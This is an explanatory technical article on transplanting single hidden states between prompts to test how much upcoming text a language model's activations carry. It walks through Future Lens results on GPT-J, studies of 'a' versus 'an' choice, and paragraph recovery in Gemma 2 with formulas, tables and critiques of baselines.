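# Transplanting Single Hidden States to Test What Future Text They Carry

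## What it means to move a hidden state into another text

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. For every piece it reads, it computes a series of internal vectors called hidden states, and it predicts the next piece from the last vector in the series. Developers typically train these models to predict only one piece ahead, yet the output can stay on topic for a whole paragraph or end a line on a rhyme. So a hidden state may contain information about text well beyond the next piece.

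Researchers have tested what future text a hidden state carries by copying the hidden state of a single token from one text into another and letting the model continue from there. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, looked for the next few words of the original text in the continuation. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, looked for the subject of the original's next paragraph. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, suggest that such methods may lead to tools for monitoring a model before it has written its output.

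### Tokens, layers and attention

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J-6B, the model in *Future Lens*, has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A hidden state is the value of that total after a particular layer, so each token in GPT-J has 28 of them besides its embedding. If $h_t^l$ stands for the state of token number $t$ after layer $l$, then

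$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $a_t^l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention and $m_t^l$ that of its feed-forward network (also called the MLP). The feed-forward network works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens.

A layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. From each token's residual stream a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the key to an index entry for the information at a token, the value to the information itself, and the query to a question about the preceding text. In the standard formulation, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, also use, the head adds the following to the residual stream of token $t$:

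$$W_O \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $q_t$ is the query of token $t$, $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value of token $s$, $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. The weights $w_{ts}$ sum to one, and the head draws mostly on tokens whose keys match the query. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries the first name to the token "Jordan", where the feed-forward layers combine the two names and retrieve the association with basketball. Another head carries that association to "plays", where the model uses it to predict the next word.

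The sum runs only over token $t$ and the tokens before it. A token's hidden states, keys and values therefore stay the same whatever text comes later (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026), so the software can store the keys and values once and reuse them. These stored vectors matter for transplants because, apart from the words that the model adds to the text, they are the only route by which the computation at one token can affect the computation at a later one. In Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from earlier tokens to the prediction at token 101 (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Each earlier token accounts for 640 of those links.

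Each hidden state thus has two jobs, as Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, puts it: it stores context for later tokens, and it predicts the next token. The prediction comes from the final layer $L$ at the last token $T$ of the text so far:

$$y_T = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_T^L))$$

The function norm rescales the vector, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token. Under temperature sampling, it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a low temperature makes it draw likely tokens more often. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

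### The transplant, step by step

Pal and colleagues explain their procedure with the unfinished sentence "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City".

1. Run the model on the Madison Square Garden text (the source run) and save the hidden state of its last token, "in", after some layer $l$.
2. Start a separate run on a generic text such as "Tell me something about" (the receiving prompt). Nothing in it points to New York.
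3. When this run has finished layer $l$, overwrite the state of its last token, "about", with the saved state of "in".
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the prediction with the one from the source run.

If the model now produces "New", and after that "York" and "City", the saved state carried enough information to steer it there. In symbols:

$$\hat{y}_M = G(c \;||\; h_M^l := h_T^l)$$

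The model $G$ maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. The source text is $x = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$, and the receiving prompt is $c = [c_1, \dots, c_M]$. The vectors $h_T^l$ and $h_M^l$ are the states after layer $l$ at the last token of the source text and of the receiving prompt, respectively. The double bar means "run under the following intervention", and $:=$ means that the right-hand vector overwrites the left-hand one. Pal and colleagues compare the altered prediction, $\hat{y}_M$, with $y_T = G(x)$, the prediction in the source text.

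To test words further ahead, they append the original continuation to the receiving prompt and keep the transplant in place:

$$\hat{y}_{M+i} = G(c + [x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+i}] \;||\; h_M^l := h_T^l)$$

This detail affects how to read their scores, because when the model has to predict "York", the text already contains "New", and "York" is a fair guess after "New" even without a transplant. A success there counts only to the extent that it beats a predictor that knows just the preceding word. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues instead let the model continue from its own tokens. This avoids giving the model such help, but an unlucky first word can change what the entire paragraph is about.

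Interpretability researchers call the general technique activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, like "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", so that any change in the output can be attributed to that difference. A transplant into an unrelated text lacks this control because the new state differs from the one it replaces in nearly every respect, but it tests whether the state can produce its original continuation without the original surrounding words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, generalized the procedure to other receiving prompts, layers and models.

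### One layer or all of them

Suppose the transplant takes place after layer 14 of GPT-J, at the token "about". Layers 1 to 14 have already computed their keys and values for that token from the receiving prompt, and these don't change. Layers 15 to 28 compute theirs from the transplanted vector and whatever their attention heads read from "Tell me something". When the model then generates "New" and processes it, attention in the first 14 layers can draw only on the generic prompt. Information from the source can reach the new token only in layers 15 to 28, through keys and values computed above the transplant.

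The higher the layer of the transplant, the fewer attention layers remain to carry information from the moved vector to later positions. After a transplant at layer 28, none remain, so the vector determines only the next token. If that token is "New" and "York" follows, the model has predicted "York" from the visible word "New".

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles both images and text, copying the residual stream at one particular token changed the model's answer when done in the lower layers, up to about layer 20. The effect faded in higher layers because the transplant came too late, after the attention heads that pass the information on had already read that token. A null result at one layer therefore cannot show that the information was never there.

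Depending on the layer, a transplant can also move different kinds of information, such as a request or a finished answer. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes transplants of residual-stream states between two question-answering prompts in the model Pythia-2.8b. Before layer 13, the transplant made no difference, and the model still answered the receiving prompt's question. After layer 27, it gave the source prompt's answer with more than 80% of the probability. At intermediate layers, every model that could do the task answered the source prompt's question using the receiving prompt's text.

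Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues overwrite the state at every layer. When later tokens attend to that position, all the keys and values there are computed from the source's states, and nothing from the receiving prompt's own token remains. This gives the source information its best chance to reach later tokens, but it doesn't show which layers mattered.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that an all-layer transplant must succeed under some conditions. Suppose two prompts of equal length, A and B, are identical except at certain positions. We run B, but in every layer we replace the keys and values at those positions with the ones from A. All other positions start with the same embeddings as in A. If their states also match A going into a given layer, then their queries and the keys and values they read match too, so their states match coming out of it. By induction they match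 A in every layer, and so does the prediction. The argument holds even for an untrained transformer with random weights. In a corresponding experiment in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), swapping all the affected keys and values at one position, in layers 30 to 35, reproduced the other run's continuation exactly. The paper rightly treats this as a check that the method works, since the outcome follows from the architecture.

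The proof does not cover a transplant into an unrelated prompt, because the other words of the source text are missing. Only experiments can show how much information carries over.

An all-layer transplant includes the final layer, and the formula for $y_T$ above depends only on the final-layer state, so the first token after the transplant has exactly the probabilities it had in the source run. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively gives the model the next token. A first word such as "Astrophysics" can settle the topic of a paragraph by itself, so a fair comparison has to give the same help to a model without a transplant.

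### Why the receiving prompt should say nothing

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues move the hidden state into a neutral prompt made up of a start-of-text marker and a double newline. If the source text were still in view, the model could read the topic from there, and a good continuation would not show what any single state carries. With the neutral prompt, the moved state is the only path from the source. If the model then writes a paragraph about the source's topic far more often than it would without the transplant, the topic must have come through that state.

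That argument establishes where the information came from, but not what form it had. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the transplant can add knowledge, so the moved vector need not have stored everything that appears in the output. The state of "in" might contain "New York City" as an upcoming phrase. Or it might contain only the information that the text names Madison Square Garden and is about to give its location, and the remaining layers might then retrieve the city. Both possibilities produce the same three words. The ambiguity is worse for a paragraph, because the model can write several plausible sentences from only a topic and its general knowledge.

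### Scoring the result

For a few tokens, researchers can check whether the model's top prediction matches the original one. Paragraphs need a looser measure, because two texts can share a meaning and hardly a word. Liang and colleagues give the small example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". The usual solution is embedding similarity: a separate model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

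$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Some papers report cosine distance, which is one minus this value. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues warn that models of this kind give too much weight to the opening tokens of a text. This bias is a problem here because an all-layer transplant automatically supplies the opening token.

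The revealed-token baseline addresses the free token. The model receives the neutral prompt and the first K tokens of the original continuation, which Pochinkov and his co-authors call "cheat" tokens, and writes the rest without a transplant. If a transplant scores about as well as this baseline does with K = 5, it helps about as much as five revealed tokens on that measure. The state need not store those five tokens, since a vague idea of the topic could produce the same score.

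A probe is a small model, often a single linear map, that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state, such as the token two places ahead. It needs no receiving prompt. Kim trained linear probes to recover the *previous* token from each layer of an ordinary 12-layer transformer. Their loss (lower is better) rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the previous token became much harder to recover as the state turned into a prediction. A known weakness of probes is that a powerful enough one can learn to work out future text from clues about past text, and its success can then be mistaken for evidence of a plan that the model never formed.

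### Readable, sufficient, used

Three questions about a hidden state are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

Future text is readable from a hidden state if a probe on that state predicts the text better than suitable baselines do. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues use readability as their working definition of planning. By this definition, a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded from the model's activations before it writes the paragraph. They add that a failure to decode a plan would not rule one out, because the method may have missed it.

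A transplant tests whether a hidden state is sufficient to produce a text. The answer always depends on the prompt and on the layers that do the remaining computation. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how little sufficiency can imply. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two. Restoring that one neuron brings back "Prize", although both words and the attention head were necessary in the original run. A late state can be sufficient because it already contains the combined result of the earlier steps.

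To test whether the model uses the state this way when it writes normally, the experimenter has to leave the original text in place, alter the one state and see whether the continuation changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does this with rhyming couplets by replacing the state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from a couplet with a different rhyme, then checking whether the model switches rhymes. Even this test can miss something, because if two components can each do a job alone, disabling only one of them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite cases in which a backup attention head takes over when the main one fails.

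A hidden state can be enough to set the topic in an empty prompt and still have little effect in ordinary writing. When a user has asked for a paragraph on monster trucks, the double newline before that paragraph may well carry the topic, but every attention head can also attend to the request itself, a few hundred tokens back.

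## GPT-J: reading the next few tokens from one state

*Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to measure how much upcoming text a single hidden state carries. Pal and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the problem, so they had no earlier results to compare with theirs. The paper covers only GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, and looks at most four tokens ahead. It still matters because later researchers adopted its methods and because its numbers are easy to misread.

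The project began with memorized text. In *Opening AI's Black Box*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, lead author Koyena Pal recalled that a few tokens of a software license could be enough for a model to recite the next ten or twenty exactly. She wondered whether something similar held for short phrases like "New York City", and whether one state might already contain the whole phrase. The usual tool at the time, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding matrix to a state from any layer and shows which next token that state makes most likely. It can show "New", but not whether "York" or "Jersey" follows.

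### Four ways to read a state

Pal and colleagues use $N$ for the number of tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token "New" is $N=0$, "York" is $N=1$ and "City" is $N=2$. For each $N$ up to 3, they compare four ways of recovering GPT-J's own prediction from $h_T^l$, the hidden state of a single token $T$ after layer $l$.

The most direct is a linear map from the state to the vocabulary:

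$$\hat{y}_{T+N} = \mathrm{softmax}(g_\theta(h_T^l))$$

The map $g_\theta$ turns the 4,096 numbers of the state into 50,400 scores, one for each token GPT-J can produce. That takes about 206 million trained weights.

Another linear map predicts a later hidden state instead of a token:

$$\hat{h}_{T+N}^L = f_\theta(h_T^l)$$

One linear map predicts the final-layer state $N$ positions ahead, and GPT-J's own decoding step turns that prediction into a token. This map needs only about 17 million weights. Both maps are probes, and Pal and colleagues trained 112 of each kind, one for every combination of layer and distance. A linear map can only weigh and add the numbers in the state, so it succeeds only where the information about the future token has a simple form.

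The remaining two methods are transplants, and they let GPT-J's own layers do the decoding. For one of them, the researchers wrote four receiving prompts by hand:

- "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", followed by an opening quotation mark
- "The multi-tokens present here are", again with an opening quotation mark
- "The concepts in this hidden state listed are:", followed by an opening bracket
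- an end-of-text marker, then "This state is describing about the following concept:"

This method involves no training.

For the last method, the learned prompt, ten trained vectors take the place of the words. They enter GPT-J where word embeddings normally would, but they need not correspond to any word. GPT-J's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the 40,960 numbers in the ten vectors, separately for each layer. The objective is

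$$\min_{c}\; \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}_{M+N};\, y_{T+N})$$

where $c$ is the learned prompt, $\hat{y}_{M+N}$ is the prediction after the transplant, and $y_{T+N}$ is the prediction in the source run. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p;\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the source run gives "York" 90% and "Jersey" 10%, a transplant that gives each of them 50% has a divergence of 0.51 (with natural logarithms), and one that gives them 89% and 11% has a divergence of about 0.0005. Training adjusts the ten vectors to reduce the average divergence over many source texts. This trains the prompt to reproduce GPT-J's whole predicted distribution, including the less likely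 tokens.

The main results use prompts trained only for $N=1$ and tested at every distance. These prompts transferred surprisingly well to the other distances, but prompts trained for other distances did poorly at $N=1$.

All the text came from the Pile, GPT-J's 825-gigabyte training set. The researchers sampled 100,000 token positions for the linear maps and used 10,000 of them for the learned prompts. They tested everything on another 1,000 positions, with an average of 535 tokens of preceding text. They kept only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. This makes the results easier to interpret but favors predictable passages, so the scores would probably be lower on unselected text. Some targets are also less impressive to predict than "York". About 18% of the tokens at $N=1$ were lower-case pieces with no space in front, such as "ension", and most such pieces just finish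 a word.

### What the four methods recovered

The table shows each method's best score across layers, as reported by Pal and colleagues. Accuracy is the percentage of test positions where the method's top token matched GPT-J's own. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-J's original run gave to the method's top token. Lower is better, and a wrong guess can still score well if GPT-J gave it a high probability.

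| Method | Next token ($N=0$) | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Hand-written prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to a later state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| **Surprisal** | | | | |
| Learned prompt | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
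| Linear map to a later state | 0.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 0.9 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 14.2 |

The main result is that the learned prompt predicted the token after next correctly 48.4% of the time. For comparison, Pal and colleagues built a bigram model, which guesses the token that most often follows the preceding one. Using counts from 900,000 Pile documents, it was right 20.1% of the time. With 1,000 test positions, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score slightly, but these effects are far too small to explain the 28-point gap.

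The hand-written prompts got 20.8% at the same distance, about the same as counting word pairs. Pal said on The Cognitive Revolution that she had also tried very short prompts, such as a lone opening bracket, with little success. David Bau, the senior author, compared the effect of inserting a state into those prompts to brain damage. The same kind of state gave 48.4% with a better prompt, so a null result may be due to the prompt rather than a lack of information in the state.

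At $N=1$, the hand-written prompts had fewer correct guesses than the linear maps but lower surprisal (8.8, against 14.1 and 15.3). So their wrong guesses were, on the whole, much more plausible to GPT-J. That makes sense if the full model still produces fluent text after a bad transplant, while a linear map's wrong guess can be any token.

The $N=0$ column was a sanity check. A transplant after the final layer should reproduce GPT-J's next-token probabilities exactly, so the two transplant methods should have scored 100%, but they scored 97.0%. Pal and colleagues do not explain the gap. It suggests a slight mismatch in the implementation or the scoring, but it is too small to affect the other comparisons.

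Accuracy at $N=1$ depended heavily on how sure GPT-J was of its next token. Pal and colleagues report the following for the learned prompt:

| GPT-J's confidence | Accuracy at $N=1$ |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

The paper suggests that users of the method can mostly trust its readings when the model is confident. That is sensible advice for using the tool, but the higher accuracy at high confidence is weaker evidence about what the states carry than it seems. The model is often confident because it is completing a stock phrase or a half-finished word, and almost any method would do better on those. To separate the effect of easier text from that of information in the states, one would need the bigram score within each confidence group.

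Names, where a few tokens form a single unit, do not account for the result. On names of several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at the three distances, slightly below its overall scores. Other fixed strings might still account for it, since the Pile contains plenty of code and boilerplate, and the paper does not score those separately.

Scores also depended on the type of the last token read. With states from layer 14, the learned prompt scored 51.9% when that token was a lower-case word with a leading space, against 20.8% for the linear map to a later state. It scored only 33.3% when the token was a number. For upper-case tokens without a leading space, it scored 23.3%, below the 29.2% of the linear map to the vocabulary, although Pal and colleagues write that it beat the linear maps on every type of token. Only about 2% of the test positions are in that group, so the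 difference may be noise.

### Why the middle layers did best

Accuracy for the next token peaks at the last layer. For the token after next, the learned prompt works best with states from layer 14, halfway up. Pal and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-J encodes the tokens further ahead in its middle layers. Bau suggested on The Cognitive Revolution that the late layers erase some of this information and use the space for something else.

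The transplant itself could explain the drop in accuracy. The later the transplant, the fewer attention layers are left to pass information on, so accuracy at $N=1$ has to fall toward the end of the stack, whatever the late states contain. The linear maps don't have this problem because they read the state directly. Their accuracy stays roughly flat across the layers and even rises a little, according to the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz. If the late layers were erasing the information wholesale, the linear maps should get worse too.

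A worked case in the paper shows the same thing at the level of words. Pal and colleagues turned the learned prompt into a visualization tool, also called Future Lens, which prints a four-token reading for every token at every layer. For the text "Marty McFly from", Pal and colleagues give these readings at the last token:

| Layer | Four-token reading |
|---|---|
| 6 | Austria book. (line break) |
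| 13 | Boston movie "Back |
| 17 | movie Back to the |
| 25 | Back to the Future |
| 26 | Back movie "Back |
| 28 | Back future. (line break) |

The film title forms gradually, is complete at layer 25 and is no longer intact one layer later. The "future" in the layer-28 reading comes from the learned prompt and the visible words, because a vector inserted after the last layer determines only one token, in this case "Back". The layer-28 reading for the previous token, "Fly", also ends in "and the future", which likewise cannot have come from the state. Users of the tool could easily mistake such words for information in the state. The readings are also rough because the tool uses a single learned prompt for all 28 layers, the one from the best-performing layer.

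### What the supplied words change

For all transplant scores beyond the next token, GPT-J has help from original tokens that the researchers add to the receiving prompt. It has one of these tokens in context at $N=1$ and three at $N=3$. This is true for both the hand-written and the learned prompts, and Pal confirmed it on The Cognitive Revolution.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that after "Madison Square Garden is located in" GPT-J gives "New" 60%, "Manhattan" 30% and "the" 10%. Suppose also that "York" follows "New" with a probability of 95% and never follows the other two. To predict the token after next without knowing the next one, a model has to average over the possibilities:

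$$p(x_{T+2} \mid x_{\le T}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\le T})\; p(x_{T+2} \mid x_{\le T}, v)$$

"York" then gets a probability of 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, compared with 95% when "New" is in the context. A state that carried only the next token could pass all three tests, because the model could get "New" from the state, "York" from "New", and "City" from "New York".

*On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) uses this kind of sum directly. The sum covers every possible sequence of intermediate tokens, so computing it is only feasible for a few steps. The results improve in larger models, which concentrate their probability on fewer candidates, leaving less to average over.

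Pal's stated reason for supplying the words is that a model that happened to start with "Manhattan" would otherwise fail every later comparison with "New York City", even if the state carried the location. Supplying the words removes this unfair penalty, but it can also make the state appear to carry information that it doesn't.

If GPT-J always picks its most probable token, it writes all four original tokens without help exactly when all four assisted predictions are right. With the learned prompt, this can happen at most 43.7% of the time, the lowest of the four scores. If hits at the different distances were independent, it would happen about 10% of the time (0.970 × 0.484 × 0.437 × 0.469). Hits probably cluster in easy passages, which would raise the rate, but each score is the best over all layers, and no single layer need reach all four. The published scores are not enough to determine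 the actual rate.

The supplied words affect the main results. Scores for the hand-written prompts rise with distance, from 20.8% to 30.0% to 36.5%. A state is unlikely to carry more about the fourth token than about the second, and Pal attributes the rise to the extra visible words. The linear maps are not given these words, and their scores fall with distance. The map to a later state drops from 29.2% to 19.0% to 15.8%. The learned prompt stays roughly level, while its lead over the hand-written prompts shrinks from 27.6 points to 13.7 and then 10.4. Its 46.9% at $N=3$ is therefore poor evidence that the state encodes the fourth token. The linear maps' scores are a better guide to the effect of distance, although they miss anything that a linear map can't extract.

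A baseline for the longer distances would have helped, since the bigram model covers only $N=1$. Pal said that the corresponding tables for sequences of three and four tokens were too large to compute, but the revealed-token baseline that Pochinkov and his co-authors later used would have needed less computation.

A related difficulty arises when a model produces several tokens at once, because guesses that are each reasonable may not fit together. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) trains a language model to predict several future tokens together, then addresses this problem by adding a small network that chooses each token using both the hidden vector and the token chosen just before it. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) gets several future tokens from Llama 3 models without any training, and cites *Future Lens* as a reason to expect that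 an unmodified model can propose them.

### Does the learned prompt read the state or do the predicting?

At $N=1$, the learned prompt scored more than twice as high as the hand-written ones with the same kind of hidden state. Either it extracts more information from the state, or it is simply a better starting point for guessing the next word of a Pile document.

The prompt's small size suggests that it reads information already in the state. Its ten vectors hold 40,960 numbers, about 400 times fewer than the linear map to a later state and 5,000 times fewer than the map to the vocabulary, which is too few to store a dictionary of phrases. The prompt is also the same for every source text, so it cannot by itself distinguish a passage about New York from one about tax law. On The Cognitive Revolution, Bau described the state as something like a pointer. In his picture, the vector identifies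 an entry in the model's weights rather than spelling out "Back to the Future", and the learned prompt triggers the lookup that produces the phrase. Pal tried to translate the trained vectors back into words and got gibberish, so nobody could have found this prompt by writing better instructions.

But the prompt also works together with a six-billion-parameter language model that is given the next token. If that token is a closing bracket in a piece of code, GPT-J could make a decent guess at what follows from the bracket alone, but "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" is a misleading introduction to code. Training the prompt might improve the score just by removing that misleading context, and ten vectors are plenty for that. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that trained prefix vectors can steer a neural network's predictions very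 effectively, even when the network is untrained, although a network trained to predict flips of coins with random bias could not be fully adapted to a mixture of two particular coins. Predicting Pile text after one visible token is a much smaller change for GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile.

The obvious control is a prompt trained in the same way without a transplanted state. Pal and colleagues don't describe such an experiment, but they trained a separate prompt for each layer, and the one for layer 28 serves as this control. A transplant at layer 28 cannot influence the token after next, so they in effect trained that prompt to predict it from the visible next token alone. The accuracy curve for $N=1$ peaks in the middle and then declines, so the states from layer 14 add something that the prompt and the visible token cannot supply. The gap between that peak and the accuracy at layer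 28 measures this contribution better than the 28-point gap between the learned prompt and the bigram model. Pal and colleagues plot the accuracy at both layers but do not compare them.

Later work on similar readers includes controls. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system in which one language model answers questions about the hidden states of another, with a trained adapter to translate between them. With a randomly initialized adapter, the system did no better than the answering model alone. Only the complete system did well at retrieving facts and summarizing the gist of a text, the tasks that required information about the specific input. Fine-tuning the answering model without a trained adapter left it much weaker at both. These results show that a trained reader can outperform such controls, though they don't tell us whether the GPT-J reader would have.

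The learned prompt very probably extracts some information from the hidden state. However, a state from layer 14 still passes through half the network, and those layers can add knowledge that the state didn't contain.

### A 2026 use: choosing between "a" and "an"

To choose between "a" and "an", a language model needs information about the word after the article, which it hasn't written yet. The choice depends on that word's sound, so "hour" takes "an" and "university" takes "a". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (September 2026), Kim and Lee used the linear version of Future Lens to study how models make this choice.

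They studied three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1b. For each layer they trained a map from the state just before the article to the final-layer state at the article, from which the model predicts the following word:

$$F_l(h_t^l) = W_l h_t^l + b_l$$

The training objective was again a KL divergence. The map's input includes neither the article nor the noun, so this setup avoids the problem of supplied words. The examples came from Wikipedia, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of "a" and "an".

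In the late layers, the map's five most probable tokens included the correct following word in about 90% of cases, far more than when Kim and Lee picked random target words instead of articles. They later repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, which is over ten times the size of GPT-J, and got 81.8% for articles against 45.1% for random words. These figures are not comparable with the 29.2% for GPT-J, because they count a hit anywhere in the top five and because the text and the filter differ. The contrast with random words is more informative because it shows that the state before an article carries more about the token after next than the state before other words does, as one would expect if the model needs the noun to choose the article.

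That makes the noun readable. To test whether the model uses it, Kim and Lee changed the state and watched the article.

1. They trained a linear classifier to tell tokens that begin with a vowel sound from tokens that begin with a consonant sound, using only the tokens' embeddings. They trained it on words where spelling and sound agree and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". It got 41 of 41 exceptions right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. The classifier's weights define a direction $d$ in the embedding space.
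2. They had constrained $W_l$ to be orthogonal, which means that it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them and that its transpose undoes it. With the transpose they could carry $d$ back to the position before the article:

$$s_l = \frac{W_l^\top d}{\lVert W_l^\top d \rVert}$$

3. They took 1,000 test examples where the model preferred "a" and 1,000 where it preferred "an". In each, they replaced the component of the state along $s_l$ with its average value for the other article and let the model continue.

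In the best layer, this one change flipped 84 to 90% of the articles, depending on the model. In the 70-billion-parameter model it flipped 86.1%. The method also worked on French, where "le" and "la" shorten to "l'" before a vowel (74.9% flipped), and on the Italian choice between "un" and "uno" (66.3%).

This goes further than *Future Lens* because the surrounding text stays in place and can counteract the state's effect. The flips may have a simpler explanation, though. They occur only in the last layers, just before the model produces its next-token prediction, so a push along $s_l$ might raise the score of "an" directly, without involving any forecast of a noun. Kim and Lee caution that they inferred the mechanism through an auxiliary probe and did not identify the exact computations behind it.

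Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested that alternative with a different method. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and decomposed the feed-forward layers into features, sparse components that each tend to respond to one concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five improved the models' performance on examples they had previously got wrong. These effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. Most of the influence therefore passed through intermediate steps, such as features that promote "an". *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that steering a model toward a particular noun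 in its answer changed the article in front of it.

The two studies seem to disagree about small models. Of the five Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen analyzed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was correct. The two smallest, with up to 1.7 billion, always chose "a". Kim and Lee found forecasts of the noun in models of one to three billion parameters, but they kept only examples where the model's first choices were the correct article and then the correct following word. Their 90% figure applies only to those examples and doesn't measure how often small models choose the correct article.

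## Gemma 2: moving a double newline to recover the next paragraph

The GPT-J experiments went no further than four tokens and gave the model words from the original text along the way. Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether a single token's states can set the subject of a whole paragraph without that help. They took the double newline between two paragraphs, moved its hidden states into an otherwise empty prompt, and compared what the model wrote next with the paragraph it had originally written. The work appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and covers one model, Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters and 42 layers.

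### The texts and their attention patterns

Gemma itself generated the source texts. Each prompt had the form "Tell me about topic 1 in k words", followed by the same request for a second topic. Pochinkov and colleagues also told the model to leave out headings and comments, so that the second paragraph would start directly after the double newline. They generated 50 texts for each of 20 topic pairs, 1,000 in all, at a temperature of 0.3.

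Before moving any states, the researchers checked whether the change of topic shows up in Gemma's attention. Near the boundary, tokens attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. In the first 18 layers, attention head outputs became more alike within a paragraph and less alike between the two paragraphs. This contrast faded from about layer 30.

The attention result makes the double newline a sensible place to look. If the words of the second paragraph rarely attend to anything before the boundary, the topic has to reach them through the boundary token and the first few words. But the attention weights are averaged over every head and layer. Gemma has hundreds of heads, so a handful could supply the topic by attending to the user's request and hardly change the average.

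### From an empty prompt to the right subject

For each source text, Pochinkov and colleagues moved the double newline's states at every layer into the neutral prompt and let Gemma write a new text from there.

They compared these texts with three sets written without a transplant. In one, Gemma got only the neutral prompt. In the other two, it also got the first one or two tokens of the original second paragraph (the revealed-token baselines with K = 1 and K = 2).

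They embedded each text with Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2* and scored it by its cosine distance to the original paragraph, so lower is better. The model is meant for sentences and short paragraphs and ignores anything after the first 384 word pieces. The last column below gives the share of the no-transplant distance that each condition removes.

| What Gemma received | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Distance removed |
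|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt only | 0.973 | 0.060 | – |
| Neutral prompt and one revealed token | 0.616 | 0.293 | 37% |
| Neutral prompt and two revealed tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 | 69% |
| Neutral prompt with transplant | 0.214 | 0.210 | 78% |

The percentages for the transplant and for two revealed tokens come from

$$\frac{0.973 - 0.214}{0.973} \approx 0.78, \qquad \frac{0.973 - 0.303}{0.973} \approx 0.69$$

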